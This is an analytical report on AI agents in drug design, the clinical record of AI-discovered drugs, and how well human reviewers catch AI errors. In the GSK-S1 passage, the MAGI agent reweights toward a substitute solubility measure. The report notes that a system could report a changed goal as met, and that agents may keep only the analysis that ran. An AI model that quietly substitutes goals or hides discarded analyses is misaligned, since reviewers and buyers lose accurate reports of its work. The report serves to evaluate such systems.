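Searching for the highest score makes errors worse, because a molecule can rank high by being overestimated as well as by being good. In each MAGI project, a molecule generator produced between about 29,000 and 205,000 structures, and the agent shortlisted 25 or fewer. Some of the top-ranked molecules were probably there because the model overrated them.

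A model's overall accuracy does not show whether it suits a particular decision. Two models with nearly the same accuracy may be good at different tasks, one at finding the few compounds worth making and the other at rejecting compounds with faults (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*).

### Nine old projects, replayed

In October 2026, Llompart and colleagues reported testing MAGI on nine past projects in which chemists had tried to improve a promising compound. Four came from GSK, four from Sanofi and one from AstraZeneca. For each project, the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given a starting compound and four related ones with their measurements, but not the project's other compounds. Sanofi's project models were also trained only on compounds made before a cut-off date.

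The agent had five rounds and shortlisted about five molecules in each. It either proposed structures itself or directed REINVENT 4, an established program that generates molecules in bulk and adjusts them to raise their score.

| Project | Main goal | Goal met, by prediction? | Accuracy of the scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK-S1 | Higher solubility | No | R² 0.48; target above all training data |
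| GSK-S2 | Higher permeability | Yes, with REINVENT only | R² 0.41; target within training range |
| GSK-S3 and GSK-S4 | Lower fat solubility | Yes | R² 0.74; targets within training range |
| AstraZeneca | Lower fat solubility | Yes | R² 0.74; target within training range |
| Sanofi, factor Xa | Stronger binding | Yes | Rank correlation above 0.4 |
| Sanofi, PPARδ | Stronger activation | Yes | Rank correlation above 0.4 |
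| Sanofi, MMP8 | Stronger inhibition | No | Rank correlation above 0.4 |
| Sanofi, renin | Stronger inhibition | No | Rank correlation about 0.31 |

R² is the share of the variation in measurements that a model accounts for. The R² values here come from general tests, not from the project's own compounds. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the hidden compounds matched the measured order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

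Llompart and colleagues conclude that success depended on how accurate the scoring models were, not on how the agent generated molecules. GSK-S1 and renin, where the scoring was weakest, both failed. Neither generation method was consistently better. REINVENT explored more varied chemistry but required four to nine times as many operations, while the language model reached the Sanofi goals more often.

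MMP8 fits the conclusion less well, because it failed even though its model had passed the same 0.4 mark as the models in the two successful Sanofi projects. General accuracy does not explain the GSK results either. The permeability model had a lower R² than the solubility model, yet GSK-S2 met its goal and GSK-S1 did not. The clearer difference is that only GSK-S1's target lay outside the training range. The conclusion is plausible but far from proven, because there were only three failures in nine projects and each project ran each method once.

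A more serious limitation is that nobody made or measured the proposed molecules. The study scored them with the same models that guided their design. The agent would therefore appear to fail whatever it proposed if a model could not predict high values, and to succeed if the predictions were too high. The study shows how scoring models limit an agent's apparent success, but not which of its molecules would have worked. The language model may also have had information about some of the hidden compounds, since GSK's chemists had published theirs in 2020 and 2021.

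For the Sanofi projects, MAGI also used Boltz-2, a model that predicts how a molecule fits into its target protein. Boltz-2's predictions agreed with those of the project's own model only for MMP8, and adding them to the score substantially changed the top-five ranking. A buyer can ask a seller to repeat a ranking with a different model. If the leading molecule drops down the list, its position depended on the choice of model.

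### A solubility target beyond the training data

In GSK-S1, the target was outside the range of the model's training data. The goal was to raise the starting compound's kinetic solubility about fourfold, from 330 to roughly 1,300 micromoles per litre. Kinetic solubility is how much of a compound stays dissolved when a concentrated solution is diluted in a water-based buffer. MAGI's model for this property was trained on 48,116 measurements, none of them above 200 micromoles per litre. All five compounds shown to the agent were already more soluble than that, and the target was more than six times that level.

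MAGI averages the predictions of three models. One is a gradient-boosted tree, which bases its predictions on values in the training data and can hardly go beyond them. The solubility target was realistic, because the most soluble of GSK's 31 hidden compounds had essentially reached it. But even if MAGI had proposed that compound, MAGI's score would probably not have shown that the compound met the target.

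The agent responded by giving more weight to a substitute, thermodynamic solubility, which is the amount of a compound that remains dissolved at equilibrium. The training data for this property covered a much wider range, and the model's R² was 0.70. The agent's later proposals scored better on the new measure.

Switching was a sensible way to keep the project moving, since the substitute model could still distinguish better molecules from worse ones. But a better score on one kind of solubility does not show that a compound meets a target for the other. The substitute model's higher R² also makes it look more accurate than it is, because R² tends to rise when the measurements are more spread out. The substitute model's typical error was about sevenfold, compared with just under threefold for the kinetic model.

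MAGI's rules kept the project's main goal fixed and recorded every change to the others. The switch therefore didn't hide the failure, and Llompart and colleagues still counted GSK-S1 as a miss. A system without these rules could report that a compound "met its solubility goal" without mentioning that the goal had changed. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for the first-day goals and comparing them with those in the final file.

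### Four chemists and 28 questions

Llompart and colleagues also asked four chemists to judge the agent's work without knowing which molecules it had designed. In 12 of the 28 questions, the chemists saw an AI proposal beside a similar real compound from the hidden set and had to pick out the AI's. None did reliably better than chance. In another 11, they chose which of several candidates to test next, and showed no preference for either AI method or for the real compounds. In the last five, they assessed the agent's explanations of how structural changes affected a compound's properties, and found them broadly plausible but incomplete.

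The proposals evidently lacked the crude faults that experts had to filter out of earlier agents' work, such as structures nobody could make. But the chemists gave at most 48 answers about which molecule came from the AI, so the margin of error is around 14 percentage points, and they may have had some ability to identify the AI's molecules.

A molecule's resemblance to real compounds is also weak grounds for investment. Chemists cannot reliably judge solubility or toxicity from a drawing, and most real compounds in a drug project never become drugs. If a seller says that experts found an AI's molecules convincing, the buyer still needs laboratory measurements of them.

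### The record in human trials

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy that advises life-science companies on AI. Its survey *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* cites an analysis, presented at the 2026 American Society of Clinical Oncology meeting, that found 117 AI-enabled products from 63 companies in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. These counts do not give a success rate, because most of the products had yet to finish Phase II and a product can complete a trial and still fail it.

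The table shows some of the best-known cases, based mainly on that survey and on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on 18 November.

| Drug and developer | Disease | Trial | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Nimbus and Takeda | Psoriasis | Two Phase III trials, measured at 16 weeks | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71%, against 11–13% on placebo | Under FDA review |
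| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Phase IIa, 71 patients, 12 weeks | Lung capacity up 98.4 mL on the top dose, down 20.3 mL on placebo | Phase III began in September 2026 |
| GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Phase I, 96 patients | Half-life of about 89 days | Two Phase III trials, about 1,600 patients |
| REC-994, Recursion | Cerebral cavernous malformation (abnormal blood vessels in the brain) | Phase II, 62 patients | Safe; lesions shrank in 50% on the high dose, against 28% on placebo | Dropped in May 2025 |
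| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase IIa, 91 adults, 28 days | Safe; missed its endpoints for itch and inflammation | Failed in April 2023 |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Phase Ib | Missed its efficacy endpoint; a marker of nerve damage rose | Verge moved away from developing its own drugs |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Blood cancer | Phase I | Two treatment-related deaths | Halted in August 2025 |
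| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase I | Favourable safety profile | Dropped in 2022 |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. Like Formation Bio's BLKR201, it blocks TYK2, the target of the approved psoriasis drug Sotyktu. Takeda bought it from Nimbus in December 2022 for $4 billion in guaranteed cash, according to BioPharma Dive. In June 2026, zasocitinib beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison (Chu, 2026, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). This is strong evidence for the molecule, but Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps psoriasis patients.

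Rentosertib is a better test of AI's ability to find new biology. Insilico credits generative AI with both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The lung-capacity result is encouraging, but the trial's primary endpoint was safety, and its 71 patients were split among placebo and several doses, so each average comes from a small group. The Phase III trial will compare the drug with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China.

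The REC-994 trial shows how misleading a small trial can be. If its high-dose, low-dose and placebo groups were about equal in size, the difference between 50% and 28% is four or five patients. *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the drug was safe in the trial but that there was little evidence it worked. Recursion called its decision to shelve REC-994 and two other drugs "data-driven".

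BEN-2293 was safe but did not relieve the symptoms it was meant to treat, and BenevolentAI then cut 180 jobs. SGR-2921 shows that modern computational design does not guarantee safety either.

### Success rates by phase

The most quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 products that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites their finding that 21 of the 24 products with Phase I results had succeeded, or about 87%. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded.

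These samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 69% to 96% for Phase I and 17% to 69% for Phase II. Citeline's industry-wide rate for Phase I is 47%, well below the Phase I interval, but its 28% rate for Phase II falls within the Phase II interval. The data therefore suggest an advantage in Phase I but cannot show whether there is one in Phase II.

The difference between the phases makes sense given what the models score. Safety in Phase I depends largely on the molecule, but efficacy in Phase II also depends on whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules but has not yet reduced the biological risk. MAGI's score, for example, has no term for whether the target matters in the disease.

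A drug can fail in Phase II even if its target was right, because too little of it reached the right tissue or because the trial was badly designed. A buyer would need to know why an AI-selected drug failed before blaming the model's choice of target.

### Which drugs count as AI-discovered?

The label "AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning. It can mean that AI proposed both the target and the molecule, or only that it sped up one step of conventional research. Jayatunga and colleagues included new molecules, biological drugs, vaccines, repurposed drugs and compounds aimed at AI-discovered targets. Repurposed drugs have often passed safety tests before, so including them may raise the Phase I success rate for reasons unrelated to how well AI designs molecules.

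Zasocitinib is the most important drug whose status as AI-designed is disputed. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an interview with a Takeda vice president, presents its design as AI-driven. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But in a PharmaVoice interview, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, declined to call a molecule dating from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". If zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, the first approval of such a drug could come within months. Otherwise, rentosertib is among the closest candidates, and its main Phase III results are not due until about October 2029.

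Many AI-selected drugs also act on well-understood targets. GB-0895, for instance, blocks TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug already targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, and colleagues, who argue that drugs based on established biology and chemistry are less likely to cause safety problems. A fairer comparison would be with conventional drugs that have equally familiar targets, whose Phase I success rate may also be above average.

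Human choices also affect the trial record of AI-selected drugs, as they affected the results of Google's co-scientist study. Chemists decide which compounds to make and executives decide which to develop, so a trial tests their selections as well as the model's. Executives also decide whether to continue afterwards. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped a drug licensed from Exscientia during a $1.5 billion cost-cutting programme, and Absci stopped funding its first AI-designed antibody after data showed that it stayed in the body longer than earlier rivals. A small company with only one or two drugs, however, has a strong reason to continue after a mediocre Phase I result, and continuing would count as a success in many datasets.

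### Better molecules, but better medicines?

These figures support a reasonable case for optimism. If 87% of AI-selected drugs passed Phase I and 40% passed Phase II, about 35% would pass both, compared with 13% at Citeline's rates. Even if later success rates were no better than usual, about 18% would reach the market instead of 6.7%. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth's summary of the analysis for the Boston Consulting Group, suggests that Phase II and III results could improve further as companies use AI to understand disease and choose targets. Kazimi expects the main benefit to come from faster learning, which would let teams abandon weak molecules sooner.

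These projections are based on small samples. If the true success rates were at the lower ends of the two confidence intervals, about 12% of drugs would pass both phases, slightly below the industry's 13%.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Bender with Shaywitz among its co-authors, calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". According to Shaywitz, the team modelled equal improvements at different stages of development and found that raising clinical success rates, especially around Phase II, would help most. Much AI work instead focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, because data on binding are plentiful. Public databases already contain more than a million such molecules, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs.

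Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, shares much of this concern despite her commercial interest in the technology. Koller argues that AI has become good at designing molecules for a chosen target, but that choosing the target remains the harder problem. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs. More efficient design could add to that crowding without helping patients whose diseases have no good target.

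Investors disagree about what would change this. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners says the field needs more biological data and faster regulation, and predicts that AI will eventually transform it. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital points out that the largest costs are in Phases II and III, and fears that AI will help mainly with simpler tasks like statistics and document writing.

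The sceptics currently have the stronger argument about efficacy, because the evidence for an AI advantage comes almost entirely from Phase I. A buyer considering an AI-selected drug just before Phase II has some reason to expect a well-made molecule, but little reason to assume a higher chance of passing that phase. The FDA's decision on zasocitinib, expected in mid-March 2027 according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), will not change this much because the drug's target was already proven. Rentosertib's Phase III trial will be more informative because AI proposed both the target and the molecule.

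## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

People choose which AI-proposed molecules to make, which drugs to buy and which trials to fund, so they have a chance to reject the AI's mistakes at each step. Whether they do depends on how well they judge a drug unaided and how seeing a model's answer changes their judgement. Direct evidence from drug investment is scarce, and almost all the experiments with AI advice come from medicine, where a reviewer looks at one patient or image at a time and the researchers know the right answer.

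### Experts forecasting trials without AI

Jonathan Kimmelman's research group at McGill University has asked medical experts to estimate a trial's chance of success and then waited for the result. The table shows how three groups of experts did. Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecasters | Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | AUC |
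|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 oncologists | Trial meets its primary endpoint | 34% | 40% | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 148 cancer specialists, without and with training | Trial meets its primary endpoint | no figure | no figure | 0.22 and 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.73 |
| Investigators leading 104 trials | Own trial meets its primary endpoint | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Investigators leading 281 trials | Own trial recruits in full | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
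| Investigators leading 536 trials | Own trial closes on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The 137 oncologists each forecast the outcomes of five trials in their own specialty. On average they were slightly too pessimistic, but they could hardly tell the successes from the failures, and their confident mistakes made their Brier score worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. A simple formula based on historical success rates did better, scoring 0.19.

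*The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports better forecasts from specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. They made 1,217 forecasts, but for only 25 trials, so their success may be partly due to which trials the researchers happened to choose.

Lead investigators can be poor forecasters of their own trials, even though they know more about them than any outsider. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Their forecasts distinguished moderately well between trials that would meet their endpoints and trials that wouldn't, but overestimated the chance of success by 16 percentage points on average. Their forecasts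 of recruitment and closing dates were much worse. In more than half of the trials, they gave full recruitment a chance of 90% or higher, and they expected most trials to close by the registered date, but few did. Their forecasts of on-time closure had a Brier score of 0.52 (lower is better), the least accurate in the table, while using the historical rate for every trial would have scored 0.14. A buyer who takes a trial's timetable from its lead investigator is therefore likely to expect results too early.

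Inside knowledge did not help in a smaller neurology study either. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, forecasts by investigators on three trials were about as accurate as those by independent experts. Only 18% of the experts beat a noncommittal forecast. After reviewing five such studies, Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) conclude in *Predicting clinical trial results* that individual experts are often uninformative, but that experts' forecasts often contain some signal about which trials will succeed, especially when combined.

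Experts do better at some other medical forecasts. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* followed 102 patients with incurable cancer whose oncologists had estimated how long they would live. Half the patients lived at least as long as predicted, as expected if the estimates were well calibrated, but individual estimates were often far off. Practice may explain the difference, because an oncologist sees how long many patients live, while an investor may buy a few dozen drugs in a career and wait years for each result.

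These results don't show whether models forecast trials better than people, because Fezzi's language models predicted whether a trial would finish, while most of these experts predicted whether it would succeed.

### Chemists who disagree about the same molecules

Expert judgement about molecules varies even more. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists at Novartis which of about 4,000 fragments they would be willing to work on. Fragments are small molecules that chemists build up into drugs. One chemist accepted 7% of the fragments and another accepted 97%. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, mostly to reject them.

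Kutchukian and colleagues then built statistical models of each chemist's choices, and one or two properties, such as the arrangement of rings, were usually enough to predict them. The chemists said they had considered about eight. One chemist's choices depended mainly on the size of the fragment, which that chemist had not listed. A written rationale is therefore a poor guide to why an expert approved a molecule.

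In Choung, Vianello and colleagues' *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Novartis chemists disagreed with each other and, to a lesser extent, with their own earlier answers. They chose the better of two molecules, and some pairs came up twice. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 to 0.40 between chemists and about 0.6 between a chemist's first and second answers.

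The results suggest that chemists are more reliable at spotting faults than at picking molecules that will succeed. This fits the MAGI test, where they showed no preference among plausible candidates. The results also mean that a single expert's approval depends heavily on who that expert is. Disagreement does not prove that anyone was wrong, because different molecules can lead to good drugs against the same target, and neither study checked which choices turned out well.

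### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes by inserting mistakes and counting how many the reviewers miss. Such tests often reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, which psychologists first described in aviation.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

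The physicians with flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These scores are averages over six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have been better off ignoring ChatGPT. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the drop in scores.

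*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones.

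Experience helped in other studies too. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured automation bias with a ratio that is above 1 when the AI misleads clinicians. The ratio was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years' experience. But the radiologists' experience was in the task they were performing. A fund partner who has worked in biotech for 20 years may never have read a toxicology report in detail, and so may be closer to a beginner on that part of the file.

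Reviewers may not notice when they have been misled. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not track whether the AI's advice was correct. They felt somewhat more confident with the AI on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

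Most of these cases were simulated, and doctors may take more care with real patients, but errors get through in practice too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

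An investment committee could catch more of a model's mistakes than these clinicians because it has weeks instead of minutes and several people read the file. But it could also miss more, because nobody can look up whether a drug will work, and a committee sees far fewer cases from which to learn where its AI tools fail.

### When people and AI work together

Wrong advice shows how people cope with a model's mistakes, but most advice from a good model is right, so it also matters whether a person with AI does better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations.

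Combinations of people and AI tended to lose performance when people had to choose between options and to gain it when they had to create something, such as text. They also gained when people were better than the AI at the task and lost when the AI was better, probably because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising which advice to ignore. Choosing an asset is a decision task, while drafting its file is closer to a creative one, so the results are more encouraging for using AI to draft files than to advise on purchases. However, the experiments date from before mid-2023, and few used language models like today's.

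Later trials show that people can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomised trial, which gave physicians the facts of a case in stages, found a modest improvement.

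The most favourable recent result comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial in which general cardiologists assessed complex cases with help from an AI system called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, such as a feature that nobody had recorded on a heart scan. With the cardiologists in charge, the assessments contained fewer errors overall, and evaluators preferred them. The 6.5% excludes any invented details that the cardiologists missed, but the better assessments suggest that they caught enough to make working with AMIE worthwhile.

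These cardiologists could check the AI's statement against the scan report in front of them, as a specialist can check a dose or an endpoint against the seller's data. A committee cannot check a 35% chance of success this way, because no report contains the right answer.

### Why mistakes get through

People more readily accept answers that are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A buyer's staff can confirm a patent's expiry date in minutes, so they don't need to trust the AI about it, but they cannot confirm a forecast. They may therefore doubt the AI least on forecasts, where doubt is most needed.

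A model's score can also influence reviewers who believe they are thinking for themselves, through *anchoring*, in which a number seen early pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose a reviewer would have given a drug a 25% chance of success, but sees the model's estimate of 60% first and settles on 45%. The file will show that the reviewer went 15 points below the model, but not that seeing the model's estimate raised the reviewer's own by 20 points. Choung and colleagues had chemists choose between pairs of molecules, instead of scoring them one at a time, partly to avoid this effect.

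The review of medical education reports that explanations of a model's advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, even though they let a reviewer look for flaws in the reasoning. A fluent explanation may also sound more certain than the evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

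Reviewers who look for independent evidence often find the same sources the model used. If an AI bases a claim about a drug's target on three published papers, a scientist who searches for support will probably find the same three. If the original experiment was wrong, the AI and the scientist will both be wrong, and the file will show two assessments in agreement. Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* that an agent may try several analyses and keep only the one that ran successfully. A reviewer who sees only that one cannot tell how much the result depended on the choice of analysis.

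Reviewers also have limited time. Bioptic's agent made competitive analyses much faster at one fund. Review improves if a fund spends the time saved on checking, but each file gets less attention than before if the fund uses that time to evaluate more assets.

People can find it hard to learn from experience when to distrust a tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted AI suggestions, even though they saw how each patient fared. Drug investors get far slower and less complete feedback.

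Reviewers also commonly trust a model too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases. In others, clinicians dismissed valid alerts or lost trust in a system after a few errors that were within its normal range. A buyer could easily overreact in the same way if its first AI-selected drug fails in Phase II, where most drugs fail however they are chosen.

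### When the reviewer needs the deal

Unlike the clinicians in these experiments, people who review drug assets often have something to gain from a wrong answer. A scientist may have worked on a drug for ten years, and a small company may have no other product. An adviser may be paid only if a deal closes. At a fee of 2%, the adviser would earn $1 million on a $50 million purchase and nothing for advising against it. Even a fund manager who favours none of the assets has usually promised investors to spend the money within a few years.

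Money already spent adds to the pressure. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a drug. The next trial costs $120 million and has a 20% chance of leading to a product worth $500 million. The expected return is $100 million, less than the trial costs, so the company should stop, whatever it has already spent. But stopping means admitting that the $100 million already spent is lost, and managers who approved that spending may prefer one more trial.

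Some direct evidence suggests that drug companies behave this way. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, a 2004 working paper, Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Companies that had never brought a drug to market moved from Phase I to Phase II more often than established companies did, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III. The gap was wider among young companies with plenty of cash. They conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to give it up, while those with several can drop the weak ones.

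The forecasting studies are consistent with this. The 137 oncologists judging trials in their field were slightly pessimistic on average, while lead investigators were too optimistic about their own trials. The two groups forecast different trials, so the comparison is rough. *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) links unwarranted belief in new treatments to Phase III trials that fail to answer their research question.

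AI could make this better or worse. A committee member with doubts can point to a low score rather than to a colleague's judgement. But a team that wants the deal may treat a high score as confirmation and a low one as a reason to adjust the inputs and rerun the forecast, which software makes easy. A company also keeps its discretion when a stopping rule is fixed in advance, as Biogen showed with Aduhelm.

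### Does human review make decisions worse?

If experts forecast poorly, disagree with one another and accept bad advice, perhaps a company should follow the model without them. Research in other fields gives this view serious support. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often matched them but were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies.

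The clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* were usually wrong when they overruled the AI. They made 1,300 assessments, recording a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. They initially disagreed with the AI 499 times and adopted its diagnosis in 79% of those cases. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they adopted the AI's and 32% of those where they overruled it, although the latter may have been harder cases. Otology professors were the most likely to overrule it and were right in 11 of 26 such cases. Junior residents were right in 8 of 48.

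Whether a review helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's errors but also spoils 10% of its correct answers. If the model is wrong on 30 items out of 100, the reviewer fixes 15 and spoils 7, for a net gain of 8. If the model is wrong on only 10, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils 9, for a net loss of 4. In general, with an error rate e, a share c of errors corrected and a share s of right answers spoiled, review helps only when

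e × c > (1 − e) × s

As models improve, their error rate e falls, and the reviewer must be more careful to remain useful. The inequality weights all mistakes equally, but a company may accept several needless rejections to avoid one bad purchase, and a regulator would certainly do so to avoid harming a patient.

Human reviewers may have information that the model lacks, such as unpublished data from the data room, the reason a scientist left or a trial site's poor reputation. In principle, this should help them catch the model's mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Lead investigators had extensive inside knowledge, yet their Brier score for predicting whether a trial would meet its endpoint was no better than that of a constant 50% forecast. Their AUC of 0.76 suggests that they knew something useful but gave badly inflated probabilities.

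Better support comes from *Harnessing medicinal chemical intuition from collective intelligence* (2024), in which Gkeka, Llompart and colleagues asked 92 Sanofi researchers to judge how molecules would behave in the body, including their absorption and toxicity. The researchers' combined answers were more accurate than an AI model's on every property except whether a molecule blocks hERG, an ion channel in the heart. Combining people and AI also looked promising for complex tasks. The team built the AI model for the comparison, and a newer one might do better.

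The case for removing human reviewers is therefore stronger for some questions than for others. Historical rates predict a trial's timetable far better than its leaders do, so a committee should have a good reason before it overrides them. For Phase II success, the published models do barely better than giving every trial a 50% chance, so reviewers have no accurate prediction to make worse. Reviewers who check facts such as a drug's owner or stage of development against the original source will seldom change a right answer to a wrong one.

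### Remedies that researchers have tested

Practice with feedback did not improve forecasts of drug trials in the one trial that tested this. Doussau and colleagues randomly assigned half of their 148 specialists to predict the outcomes of five finished trials and then learn how accurate they had been. Their later forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.22 for the other specialists, which is no real difference. Five trials is very little practice, though, so the result does not rule out a benefit from tracking accuracy for years.

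Warnings about error look more promising. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students played the part of clinicians and sorted fictitious tissue samples with AI advice. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest received no information. Warning students of the risk reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. But the effect may not last for analysts who review many files after reading a warning, and the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice after 20 hours of training.

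*Confidence signals* are meant to direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed one for a randomised trial with 72 physicians. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, physicians see the model's usual accuracy and a colour that shows its confidence in each case. Such signals can help only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. DeepSeek's forecasts in Fezzi's study were mostly 0 or 100, so a colour based on them would usually have shown high confidence and given reviewers little reason to check.

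*Judging first* means writing down an answer before seeing the AI's. This keeps the AI from anchoring the first estimate, but it does not make people better at using the advice that follows. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task. In the ear study, by contrast, clinicians recorded a diagnosis first and still deferred to the AI in most disagreements. Judging first therefore suits a model that is often wrong, but it can lead reviewers to reject correct advice from a model that is usually right.

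*Combining independent forecasts* has the clearest mathematical basis. For any group of forecasts of one event,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of the forecasts

Suppose three reviewers give a drug a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of success, and it fails. Their squared errors are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, which average 0.31. Their average forecast is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts. The average forecast's squared error is never higher than the reviewers' average squared error, and the gap is larger when the reviewers disagree more.

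Averaging the 137 oncologists' forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25, as this rule implies. But the averaged forecasts were no better at telling successful trials from failures, with an AUC of 0.43. In the neurology study, averages rarely beat a noncommittal forecast. Averaging removes the scatter between people but leaves any mistake they share, so it helps much less when five committee members have all seen the same AI score than when none of them have.

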